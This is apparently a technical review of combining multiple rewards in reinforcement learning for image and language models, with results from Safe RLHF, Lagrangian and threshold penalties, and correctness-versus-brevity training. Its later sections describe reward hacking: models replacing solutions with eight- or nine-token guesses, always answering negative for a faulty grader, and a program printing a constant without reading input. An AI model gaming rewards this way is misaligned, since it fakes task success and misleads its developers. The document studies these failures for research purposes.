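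| Fixed sum, 1:1 | 0.861 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
| SARS with fixed 1:1 weights | 0.811 | 0.278 | 7.23 |
| TDW with a plain sum | 0.795 | 0.295 | 7.95 |
| SARS and TDW | 0.812 | 0.301 | 8.32 |
| SARS and TDW, with max in place of tanh | 0.884 | 0.276 | 6.26 |

The full method scores higher than UNO on DINO and HPS-v3 and only 0.003 lower on CLIP-T. Across 200 test cases, human annotators also preferred it to UNO, by 54% to 21% for likeness and by 50% to 22% for following the prompt and overall quality. The rest were ties. The annotators did not compare it with the fixed-sum runs.

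The run with TDW alone is the most relevant to the question of fixed weights. TDW changes the weights while a picture forms, but it follows the same schedule at every training update, and the rewards are still combined in a linear sum. DINO and HPS-v3 both finished above their starting values, so a weight schedule that stays fixed throughout training does not always produce the collapse.

Timing appears to matter more than the average weight. If the transition is symmetrical, the prompt's weight under TDW averages about 0.52 over the 25 steps, close to the 0.5 of the equal-weight run. Huang and colleagues also reversed the schedule, so that likeness came first. Without SARS, DINO then fell to 0.605 and HPS-v3 to 5.65. Both scores are well below those of UNO, the untrained model, so this is a training failure rather than a trade-off. However, the equal-weight run doesn't fit the timing explanation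 well, because its constant weights lie between the two schedules but its DINO score of 0.861 was higher than either.

### Whether the fixed weights were the cause

A real trade-off cannot explain all of the loss. In the last row of the table, the max run beats the equal-weight run on DINO, CLIP-T and HPS-v3, but is slightly behind on CLIP-I, a second measure of likeness (0.899 against 0.912). Customized-GRPO beats the 1:1.5 run on all four measures. On DINO and HPS-v3, the scores closest to the two training rewards, each fixed-sum run is therefore dominated by a policy trained from the same starting model on the same data.

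Badly chosen weights are much harder to rule out. Huang and colleagues report only two fixed ratios, and moving from 1:1 to 1:1.5 recovered most of the lost prompt-following, so the effect of other ratios, such as 1:1.2 or 1:2, is unknown. For their own method, they compared five values of α and five ranges of weights on the same benchmark used for the final comparison. TDW on its own does better than the 1:1.5 run on HPS-v3 but slightly worse on the other three measures. Better-tuned fixed weights might have closed much of the remaining gap.

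Unequal reward scales are an unlikely explanation, because Huang and colleagues standardised each reward before adding the two. The choice of reward models is a more plausible one. With CLIP-I and CLIP-T as the rewards, Customized-GRPO raised DINO to 0.832 but lowered HPS-v3 to 5.24 and CLIP-T from 0.304 to 0.213. CLIP-T fell even though it was one of the rewards and both remedies were in use.

My best guess at a common cause is copying, though this has not been tested directly. Making the output look more like the reference is the same change for every prompt, whereas following the prompt better requires a different change each time. With about eight prompts per update, the changes toward copying could accumulate while those toward following prompts partly average out.

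Single-reward runs on the same task are consistent with this pattern. *DreamVAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a different kind of image model, which generates an image at successively higher resolutions. With likeness as the only reward, DINO rose from 0.744 to 0.810 and CLIP-T fell from 0.307 to 0.270. The paper attributes this to the model replicating the reference subject.

They then added a prompt reward in a fixed weighted sum and tried five ratios:

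| Likeness : prompt | DINO | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.744 | 0.307 |
| 3:1 | 0.777 | 0.300 |
| 2:1 | 0.774 | 0.300 |
| 1:1 | 0.770 | 0.304 |
| 1:2 | 0.764 | 0.310 |
| 1:3 | 0.760 | 0.308 |

At ratios of 1:2 and 1:3, both scores finished above their starting values, so a sum with fixed weights can improve both objectives on this task. The gains in CLIP-T are tiny and could disappear if the training were repeated. CLIP-T's weak dependence on the ratio is more informative. Changing the ratio ninefold moved CLIP-T by at most 0.010, whereas for UNO a change from 1:1 to 1:1.5 moved it by 0.063. Jiang and colleagues kept a KL penalty, which may have stopped the model from drifting into copying, but they also used a different architecture and different rewards, and they standardised the sum instead of each reward, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these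 differences.

Another way to remove the incentive to copy is to stop paying for likeness once there is enough of it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DivRL*, worked on a related conflict, between likeness and structural diversity, meaning how far the layout departs from the reference picture. They first trained on diversity D alone. In a second stage they brought in a likeness score V with a threshold of 0.5:

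R = D, if V ≥ 0.5

R = D − 5(0.5 − V)², if V < 0.5

A picture with V = 0.3 is penalized 0.2, while pictures at 0.6 and 0.9 are not penalized, so a perfect copy has no advantage over an adequate likeness. Training on likeness alone raised V from 0.605 to 0.688 and lowered D from 0.659 to 0.608. Training on diversity alone lowered V to 0.562 and raised D to 0.704. The two-stage method raised both slightly, V to 0.614 and D to 0.689. Wang and colleagues write that linear weighting was unstable, but their main results don't include a fixed-sum run for comparison.

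### Text-to-image models with two and four rewards

Rewards can conflict even when there is no reference picture to copy. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates images from text, on one reward at a time. Training on HPS, an earlier version of the preference score, led to vivid, oversaturated pictures and lower scores for matching the prompt. Training on GDino, which uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present, led to simpler scenes and lower aesthetic scores. Both declines occurred without a second reward competing with the first.

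Training on both together gave steadier and more moderate gains. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges the images.

| Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| GDino | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

The combined run does better than the starting model and both single-reward runs on every measure. Hong and colleagues still call the improvement partial, because the pictures remained oversaturated and often contained distorted or duplicated objects. Neither reward reliably detects such faults, so no choice of weights can correct them. In a test on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one visibly faulty picture and one clean one, HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, and GDino gave both pictures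 the same score in 143.

*APEX* (2026) argues for adjusting the weights according to training progress. It trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, another text-to-image model, on four rewards: accuracy of text in the image, human preference (PickScore), freedom from distortion (DeQA) and aesthetics.

| Training | Text accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
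| Text accuracy alone | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

Training with the fixed weighted sum improved all four scores, so the result is uneven progress, not competitive degradation. The paper warns of see-saw oscillations, but it describes the fixed-weight run as reaching a plateau, with text accuracy near 0.88 and aesthetics stagnant. APEX does better than this run on three scores and worse on text accuracy. The headline 10.9-fold improvement is the product of the four gains, the largest of which is in aesthetics (0.53 against 0.12).

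*APEX* attributes the imbalance mainly to "variance hijacking". If GRPO adds the raw rewards and standardises only the total, a reward that varies more within a group has more influence. For example, if text accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 within a group and rescaled aesthetics 0.02, equal nominal weights give text accuracy fifteen times the effective weight. APEX standardises each reward, adds them with weights, and standardises the total again. It then sets the weights from a priority score Ψ for each reward:

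w_k = e^(Ψ_k) / Σ e^(Ψ_j), where Ψ_k = learning × conflict × need

The learning factor is the reward's share of the total gradient length. The conflict factor starts at 1 and falls as the reward's gradient more strongly opposes those of the other rewards. The need factor rises from 1 towards 2 as the reward's distance from an estimated ceiling increases.

These weights usually stay close to equal. For example, if one reward supplies 55% of the gradient length and the other three supply 15% each, with no conflict and a need factor of 1.1 for all, the first gets a weight of 0.34 and the others get 0.22 each. The learning factor also gives more weight to rewards with long gradients. Text accuracy had consistently long gradients, so this factor adds weight to the reward that supposedly dominated. The standardising is therefore a more likely source of the improvement than the changing weights.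 In the ablations, the three visual scores stagnated without standardising, while removing any one priority factor lowered the combined measure by 10% to 15%. The ablations don't include a run with the same standardising and fixed equal weights, which would test this explanation.

The evidence for conflict near the end of training is also ambiguous. The variance of the combined advantage, measured before the second standardising, fell from about 0.40 to 0.28, which *APEX* interprets as the rewards becoming negatively correlated. But four uncorrelated rewards with equal weights would give a variance of 0.25, so at near-equal weights the fall could mean that the rewards began with a mild positive correlation and lost most of it.

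Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, rescale gradients instead of rewards. Their method, also known as Reward-Instruct, does not estimate a policy gradient from samples. It differentiates each reward directly with respect to the generated picture x. With a plain weighted sum, the CLIP score for matching the prompt failed to reach a high value. They then divided each reward's weight by the length of its gradient:

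w_i = ŵ_i / |∂R_i/∂x|

where ŵ_i is the nominal weight. After this change all the rewards they tracked rose well. The nominal weights stay fixed, but the effective weights change with every picture, so a reward with steep gradients can no longer drown out the others.

When two rewards have equal nominal weights under this rule, a small change to the picture along the combined direction lowers neither reward to first order. If u₁ and u₂ are the two gradients scaled to length 1, and φ is the angle between them, the first reward changes in proportion to u₁·(u₁ + u₂) = 1 + cos φ, which is never negative. The same holds for the second reward. This guarantee applies to changes in the picture itself, but training changes the generator's parameters, which many prompts share, so an update that helps one picture can still make another worse.

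## Helpfulness against harmlessness under seven fixed weights

A collapse at one or two fixed ratios does not show that every ratio would fail. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) examined this in a language model by comparing training at seven fixed weights with training at a weight that changed along the way.

The two objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. They conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, because a thorough answer is helpful but causes harm that a refusal would avoid.

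### Two scores and seven weights

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. They trained C to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. In the first round of training, the sign of C matched the safety label for 95.6% of test responses.

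The fixed-weight runs used the reward

R_ν = R − ν·C

with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. This is a fixed weighted sum with a weight of 1 on R and ν on −C. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with Alpaca-7B's, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

Dai and colleagues report that training with the two lowest or three highest weights over-optimised one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still produced smaller improvements than the adaptive weight. They plot the win rates without stating the values, so the size of the gap is unclear.

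Raising ν may also have weakened the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, relative to the reward. In the adaptive runs, Dai and colleagues divided the combined reward by one plus the weight, which kept the penalty equally strong relative to the reward at every weight. Their formula for the fixed runs doesn't include this division. If they trained on it as written, with the same penalty coefficient, the penalty matched the adaptive run's at ν = 1 but was about fifty times weaker at ν = 100. Some of the over-optimisation at high weights could then be due to the drift this allowed.

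In the best-known results from *Safe RLHF*, three rounds of training with adaptive weights cut the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%. Those rounds also added new preference data and, from the second round, prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how adaptive weights compare with fixed ones.

### How a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight

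The adaptive method starts from a limit on harm instead of a weight. Let J_R be the policy's average reward and J_C its average cost, measured relative to the limit. The goal is to maximise J_R while keeping J_C at or below zero. The Lagrangian method combines the two into J_R − λJ_C, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and repeats three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and update a running average of their costs.
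2. Update the policy on (R − λC)/(1 + λ), treating λ as fixed.
3. Raise λ if the average cost is over the limit and lower it if the cost is under.

For the third step, Dai and colleagues used

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·J_C

with α = 0.01 and λ = 1 at the start of the first round. If the average cost is 2 above the limit, the first update raises λ to about 1.02. If the cost stayed there, λ would double in about 25 updates.

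A small example shows how the weight and the policy interact. Suppose a model has two possible responses to a dangerous request. A full answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. If the model gives the full answer with probability p, then J_R = 2p and J_C = 2p − 1. The limit allows p to be at most ½. (An average constraint lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. Dai and colleagues used one because they found it hard to guarantee the safety of every response.)

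The full answer's total reward is higher than the refusal's by 2 − 2λ. Training therefore moves towards always answering when the fixed weight λ is below 1, and towards always refusing when it is above 1. When λ is 1, the two totals are equal and training leaves p unchanged.

Now the multiplier λ adapts. The policy first takes the idealised probability step behind the covariance law, with a step size of ½, which changes the log-odds of the full answer by 1 − λ. Then λ changes by half the new average cost, but never drops below zero.

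| Step | Full answers | Average cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.04 | 2.01 |
| 9 | 15% | −0.70 | 1.44 |
| 11 | 10% | −0.80 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 46% | −0.08 | 0 |

The violation is largest at step 4, but λ keeps rising until step 7 because it adds up every violation. By then the model is almost back at the limit but the penalty is at its strongest, so training makes the model refuse too often. λ then falls too late, and the cycle starts again at step 14.

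Here helpfulness and harmlessness do alternate, and small, exact steps on a fixed weighted sum can't produce that cycle. Shrinking both updates by the same factor slows the cycle, but the share of full answers still swings between about 10% and 90%.

### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed the same delay in simulated robots. When they trained a four-legged robot to press buttons while limiting its contact with hazards, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

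Their analysis builds on earlier work by Platt and Barr. If θ stands for the parameters and the updates are small enough to treat as continuous, the parameters obey

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + α·J_C·∇J_C = 0

where each dot is a rate of change over training. This is the equation of a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy towards the limit, and A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, acts as the friction. In the two-answer example, J_R and J_C are straight lines in p, so nothing damps the swings. A KL penalty adds curvature and therefore friction.

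Stooke and colleagues added friction through the multiplier itself, using a controller that is common in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current violation, I is the accumulated violation, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The usual multiplier has only the I term. The Δ term responds as soon as the cost crosses the limit and decreases as soon as the cost does, while the ∂ term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit.

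In the two-answer example, adding the current average cost to the accumulated multiplier ends the cycle. The share of full answers peaks at 79%, falls to 48% by step 7 and returns to 50% by step 14, when λ is 1.00.

Stooke and colleagues found similar behavior in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks with hazards. With the usual multiplier, they saw oscillations or overshoot that settled slowly in most environments. Speeding up the multiplier λ shrank the swings but eventually lowered the reward, because λ kept jumping between extremes. Adding the term for the current violation removed most of the oscillation. In the task they examined most closely, it also reached combinations of high reward and low accumulated violation that the usual multiplier did not reach at any speed they tried.

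*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated term grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces the running sum with a weighted running average. But an average of violations returns to zero once the violations stop, so the penalty disappears too. If the limit can hold only under a steady penalty, the policy has to settle slightly above the limit.

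### What adaptation adds to a good fixed weight

If adaptive training converges, λ stops changing and the policy is at a stationary point of J_R − λJ_C, which is an ordinary fixed weighted sum. A run with ν fixed at that value from the start has the same stationary point. Showing that adaptive weighting is better therefore requires a comparison with a run that fixes ν at the multiplier's final value, which Dai and colleagues do not report. Their middle weights were 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, so the best fixed weight could easily fall between two of the weights they tested.

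In the two-answer example, a small change in the weight can change the result sharply. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response half the time, the best policy gives the full answer 88% of the time at ν = 0.9, 50% at ν = 1 and 12% at ν = 1.1. A real model answers many prompts whose preferred answers switch at different weights, so its averages should change more gradually, but a sweep that doubles the weight at each step could still miss a good compromise.

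In this example, adapting the weight can also break a tie. Without the KL penalty, a fixed weight of 1 leaves the two responses tied, whereas a well-damped multiplier brings the policy to the limit. With the penalty, that same policy is the single best one for a fixed weight of 1. Dai and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, so breaking ties is probably not the main reason for their result.

A more practical benefit is that a multiplier searches for the weight within a single run, while a sweep needs one run per weight. The multiplier still needs tuning, however. Dai and colleagues had to choose the limit, the starting multiplier and its learning rate, and they changed all three after the first round. For example, they tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3.

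The multiplier's path may also matter, because a multiplier that starts high and later falls could lead a neural network to a different policy than a constant weight would, even if both runs end at the same value. Two controls would separate these explanations. One would train with ν fixed at the final λ. The other would replay the whole sequence of λ from one run in a second run with a different random seed. If the replay did equally well, the benefit would come from the schedule and not from responding to the measured cost.

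For robots, Stooke and colleagues have a stronger case for adaptation because they want to limit harm at every stage of training. The pressure on cost changes as the robot learns, so even a multiplier that starts at its ideal final value may need to move. Developers who release a language model only after training care mostly about the final policy. An adaptive multiplier does not guarantee a good one, and in training for short answers some Lagrangian runs still lost correctness. (Other work on dialogue keeps the two gradients separate and changes how they are combined.)

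### A fixed penalty that starts at a threshold

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for dropping the adaptive multiplier. They object that Lagrangian methods guarantee safety only on average across training, and that developers cannot usefully average the parameters of a large model. In the table's 14-step cycle, for example, the share of full answers averages about 50%, as the limit requires, but a developer who stops at step 4 gets a model that gives the harmful answer 90% of the time.

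They maximise

J_R − λ·max(J_C, 0)

with λ fixed. Below the limit, the penalty is zero and training pursues helpfulness alone. Above it, the objective is the familiar J_R − λJ_C. A plain weighted sum, by contrast, keeps rewarding lower cost however safe the model already is.

In the two-answer example, a plain sum with a weight of 20 leads to refusing every time. With the threshold, p = ½ is the best policy for any weight above 1, including 20, so the developer only needs to choose a weight that is large enough.

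Real updates have a finite size, though, and a large penalty can make them overshoot. With λ = 20 and the step size used in the table, the log-odds rise by 1 per step below the limit and fall by 19 in one step above it. The model would go from answering half the time to almost never answering, then take around 19 steps to recover. With steps a hundred times smaller, the share of full answers would stay between about 45% and 50%. Clipping would also limit large updates.

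The penalty in this example is active on about one step in twenty, so its average weight is 20/20 = 1, the same value that the damped multiplier reached. The effective weight changes with the policy even though the nominal weight is fixed. Pandit and colleagues similarly apply the cost gradient only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. Near the limit, random variation between batches can turn the gradient on or off.

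If no reward exceeds R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the theorem guarantees that the best policy under the penalised objective is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, and that its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof also assumes that average rewards are not negative. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, the same argument needs λ to be twice as large. The bound is loose at the training weight of 20. The cost model gives scores from 0 to 1, and the theorem guarantees an excess of at most 0.1 only if rewards are no larger than 2.

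In practice, a larger penalty reduced helpfulness. Pandit and colleagues found that a fixed λ of 30 moved every response they tested into the safe region but pushed many into the low-reward region. Under the idealised objective, a large enough λ should not cause this loss, so plausible explanations are overshoot, noisy batches or errors in the cost model.

To compare the penalty with the multiplier, they trained four models, one for each combination of the two training methods and two cost models. One cost model came from *Safe RLHF*, and they trained the other themselves using only safe and unsafe labels. Human evaluators judged the models' responses to the team's own prompts and to JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training.

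| Cost model | Training | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty did better with both cost models. More responses were both safe and helpful, so the gain wasn't simply due to more refusals. Each row is a single trained model, however, so some of the difference could be chance. The results support a fixed penalty over this particular multiplier, but without a run on the plain sum R − νC, they don't show that the threshold was responsible.

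The cost model made at least as much difference to safety as the training method. On 1,000 test responses from the *Safe RLHF* data, Pandit and colleagues found that the older cost model classified 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 57.8%, compared with the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues reported across their three rounds. This large gap suggests that the two teams used different versions of the model or interpreted its scores differently, so the baseline in the table may be weaker than the original.

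Errors of this kind matter more once a method has a threshold. Adding a constant to every cost has no effect with a plain weighted sum, because computing the advantage subtracts it, but it shifts the limit when the method uses a multiplier or a threshold penalty. If the cost model scores most safe answers as harmful, training will keep pushing for more refusals even when the policy is already safe enough.

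### Requiring confidence in the limit

A model can also meet the limit on its training samples by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two stages. They first train with a Lagrange multiplier on a stricter constraint, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost. They then test the trained model on prompts held back from training and reject it unless

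mean cost + t·s/√m ≤ the limit

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test responses, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

For example, suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 3 and the accepted risk of error is 10%. With 1,000 responses, the upper bound is about −0.08, so the model passes, but with 100 the bound rises to about 0.19 and it fails.

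This keeps the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit no higher than the chosen risk. The guarantee assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It applies only to the cost model's average score, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses.

With an allowed failure risk of 10%, Chittepu and colleagues saw no failures in 30 trials on a small model. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, but the researchers resampled the training data from a common pool. They also tested five limits on a larger model, once each. Their method met all five, while *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest.

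The gain in safety did not appear to reduce helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 unseen prompts. It rated the new method's response more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29, with the rest tied. The comparison covered only one trained model from each method, and both used a multiplier.

The held-out test does not depend on how a developer chose the weights, so it would also work for a fixed-weight sweep. A developer could train seven models, test each with a seventh of the accepted risk to account for running seven tests, and keep the most helpful model that passes.

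## Correct answers against short answers

A model can score well on harmlessness by refusing every request, and it can earn a brevity reward even more easily by stopping after a few tokens. There is no similar shortcut to correct answers. In work by Li and colleagues, a brevity reward led a model to replace a 205-token solution with an eight-token guess. They also built a small mathematical model of training with one hard reward and one easy one, then tested its predictions on language models.

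### Two rewards and three actions

In the mathematical model, the policy sees one prompt and picks one of three actions. Correctness is the primary reward and brevity the auxiliary one, and each is either 0 or 1. Chance decides the outcome of an action, with these probabilities:

| Action | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
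| Aim for brevity | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Aim for correctness | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The parameter η is the chance that a response earns both rewards, so it measures how compatible they are. The parameter ρ is the chance that an attempt at correctness succeeds in the remaining cases, so a hard problem has a low ρ.

A rule for combining two rewards is symmetric if swapping them leaves the combined reward unchanged, as in an equal-weight sum. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update drives the probability of the brevity action to 1 under any symmetric rule that assigns a higher value to earning one reward than to earning neither, and at least as high a value to earning both as to earning one. The result holds for any starting policy, as long as η and ρ are both below 1.

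The proof compares the two actions case by case. Both earn the double reward with probability η, so those cases cancel. In the rest, the brevity action always earns one reward, while the correctness action earns one with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. A symmetric rule pays the same for either single reward, so the brevity action leads by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (value of one reward − value of none)

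With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and an unweighted sum of the two rewards, the brevity action has an average score of 1.10 and the correctness action 1.01. GRPO preserves this order because raising a response's score never lowers its advantage, whatever the other responses in the group score.

Brevity can take over late in training. Li and colleagues started a policy at 50% giving up, 45% correctness and 5% brevity, with the same η and ρ. The correctness action became more common at first, as in the earlier example with no short correct answer. Brevity reached 99% only after about 10,000 updates.

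Most of this theorem is about the objective. The brevity action has the higher expected sum, so any reliable optimiser would choose it. Whether that is a failure depends on what the developer wants. With ρ = 0.3 and η = 0, even a developer who values correctness three times as much as brevity should prefer the brevity action, because it is worth 1 to them and the alternative is worth 0.9.

The theorem also depends on the strong assumption that a guess is as likely as a serious attempt to be both correct and short. Real models have a fourth option, which is to reason briefly and stay under the limit. If such responses were always short and more often right than guesses, they would earn a higher sum, and the objective would no longer favour guessing.

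### What happened to the language models

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps on hard problems from Big-Math, a collection of mathematics questions. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, and any response under 200 tokens received the brevity reward. The main runs had no KL penalty. The results below are for the 4B model on 1,498 held-out problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts, and accuracy is the share of single attempts that are correct.

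| Training reward | Pass@4 | Accuracy | Short | Correct and short | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 497 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.118 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.207 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 9 |
| Credit only if correct and short | 0.219 | 0.205 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 9 |
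| Brevity credited only if correct | 0.581 | 0.438 | 0.705 | 0.332 | 175 |

A nine-token response has room for only the answer, without any working. Both weighted sums led to responses like this, and accuracy was about 30 points lower than with training on correctness alone.

Comparing the equal-sum run with the starting model would hide the degradation, because the run finished higher on both rewards. The starting model's responses averaged 497 tokens out of a possible 512, which suggests that it rarely reached an answer, so even guessing would have improved its correctness. The correctness-only run shows how much the model could have learned.

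A second auxiliary reward simulated a faulty grader by giving credit for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer. When the two rewards were added with equal weights, the 4B model learned to give a negative answer every time. Its accuracy fell from 0.048 to 0.034, leaving it less accurate than the starting model.

Programming tasks gave similar results. The primary reward was for passing all of a program's tests, and the auxiliary reward was for a short running time. With a limit of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can meet, training on the equally weighted sum lowered the 4B model's pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350, while training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the experiment met, pass@4 fell to 0.108. One program from the 1.7B model printed a constant without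 reading its input.

Li and colleagues designed these auxiliary rewards themselves, and all of them have sharp thresholds that a model can meet without attempting the task. The experiments therefore show that easy rewards can crowd out hard ones, but not how often this happens with the rewards developers normally use.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. Writing R_P for correctness and R_A for brevity, the training reward is

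R_TAG = R_P(1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much brevity matters. At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns ½, and a short correct answer earns 1. In the mathematical model, this reward leads GRPO to the correctness action from any start, provided that ρ is above zero and η below 1.

Multiplying out the formula gives

R_TAG = [1/(1 + λ)]·R_P + [λ/(1 + λ)]·R_P·R_A

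This is still a linear sum with fixed weights, but its second term now rewards answers that are both correct and short, rather than all short answers. TAG's success therefore counts against the idea that constant weights are inherently harmful.

Training the 4B model with TAG instead of on correctness alone cut the average response from 310 tokens to 175, but lowered pass@4 by about five points and single-attempt accuracy by six and a half. On the 1.7B model, accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, below the 0.310 reached with correctness alone. In the 60-millisecond programming task, TAG matched the 4B correctness-only run on pass@4 and reduced average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. One of the 1.7B model's programs replaced a nested loop with a single pass through the data.

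Even with the gate, the model gave short answers to problems it could not solve. About 37% of the 4B model's responses under TAG were short and wrong, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. TAG does not reward such responses, so the most likely explanation is that a tendency to answer briefly, learned on easy problems, spread to harder ones through the shared parameters.

Withholding reward from short wrong answers isn't enough either. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short still produced the same nine-token responses. This rule gave no reward for long correct answers, and the starting model was correct and short only 0.3% of the time, so training probably reinforced lucky guesses before the model had learned to solve the problems. The model trained this way was correct and short 20.5% of the time, against 33.2% for the TAG model, so its training did not reach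 the maximum of its own reward. TAG avoids this problem by rewarding any correct answer and adding a bonus for brevity.

Other experiments support applying length rewards and penalties only to correct answers. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a length reward applied only to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than one applied to all answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) found that restricting the length penalty to correct answers removed the main cause of collapse, but one run with this restriction still collapsed midway through training.

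A gate requires someone to decide which reward comes first. Li and colleagues automate this choice by training briefly on each reward alone and selecting the one that changes the policy least per token. This procedure selected correctness every time. Developers who already know they want correct answers can skip it, and may prefer to, since a small change in the policy does not prove that a reward is trustworthy.

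### How GRPO can erase a small weight

Keeping the plain sum and giving brevity a small weight can fail because GRPO standardises scores within a group.

Suppose none of eight attempts at a problem is correct, and just one is short. If brevity has weight w, that attempt scores w and the other seven score 0. The mean is w/8 and the standard deviation is w√7/8, so the short attempt's advantage is

(w − w/8) / (w√7/8) = 7/√7 = √7 ≈ 2.65

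The weight cancels, so a weight of 0.001 pushes the model towards the short wrong answer as hard as a weight of 1. *CONCUR* (2026) shows that the magnitude is 7/√8, or about 2.47, in implementations that divide by n − 1 when they compute the variance.

One correct attempt in the group changes the result. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and that one attempt is correct and long, one is short and wrong, and six earn nothing. The correct attempt has an advantage of +2.63 and the short one −0.08. The small weight on brevity works as the developer intended only because the group contains a correct answer for comparison.

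On hard problems, a group of attempts often contains no correct answer. If the 4B model solved every problem with its starting accuracy of 4.9%, about 67% of groups of eight would contain no correct attempt. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the share higher at the same average accuracy. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *COPO* that correctness gives GRPO no signal in such groups, since every advantage is zero, and that such groups are the majority for small models. When an easy reward is added, these groups train the model to earn that reward instead. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025), one recipe for training a half-billion-parameter model shortened its responses and improved its reward for giving an integer, while its correctness reward stayed low.

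*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for any group in which the main reward is constant. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The derivation also shows that the weight matters again once the weighted spread of the auxiliary reward is no longer much larger than this constant.

A gate doesn't prevent erasure in groups where every answer is correct. If all eight answers are correct and only one is short, TAG gives the short one an advantage of √7 for any positive λ. That update doesn't directly reinforce any wrong answer, but the pressure for brevity is at full strength on every problem the model has mastered. This may explain some of TAG's loss of accuracy.

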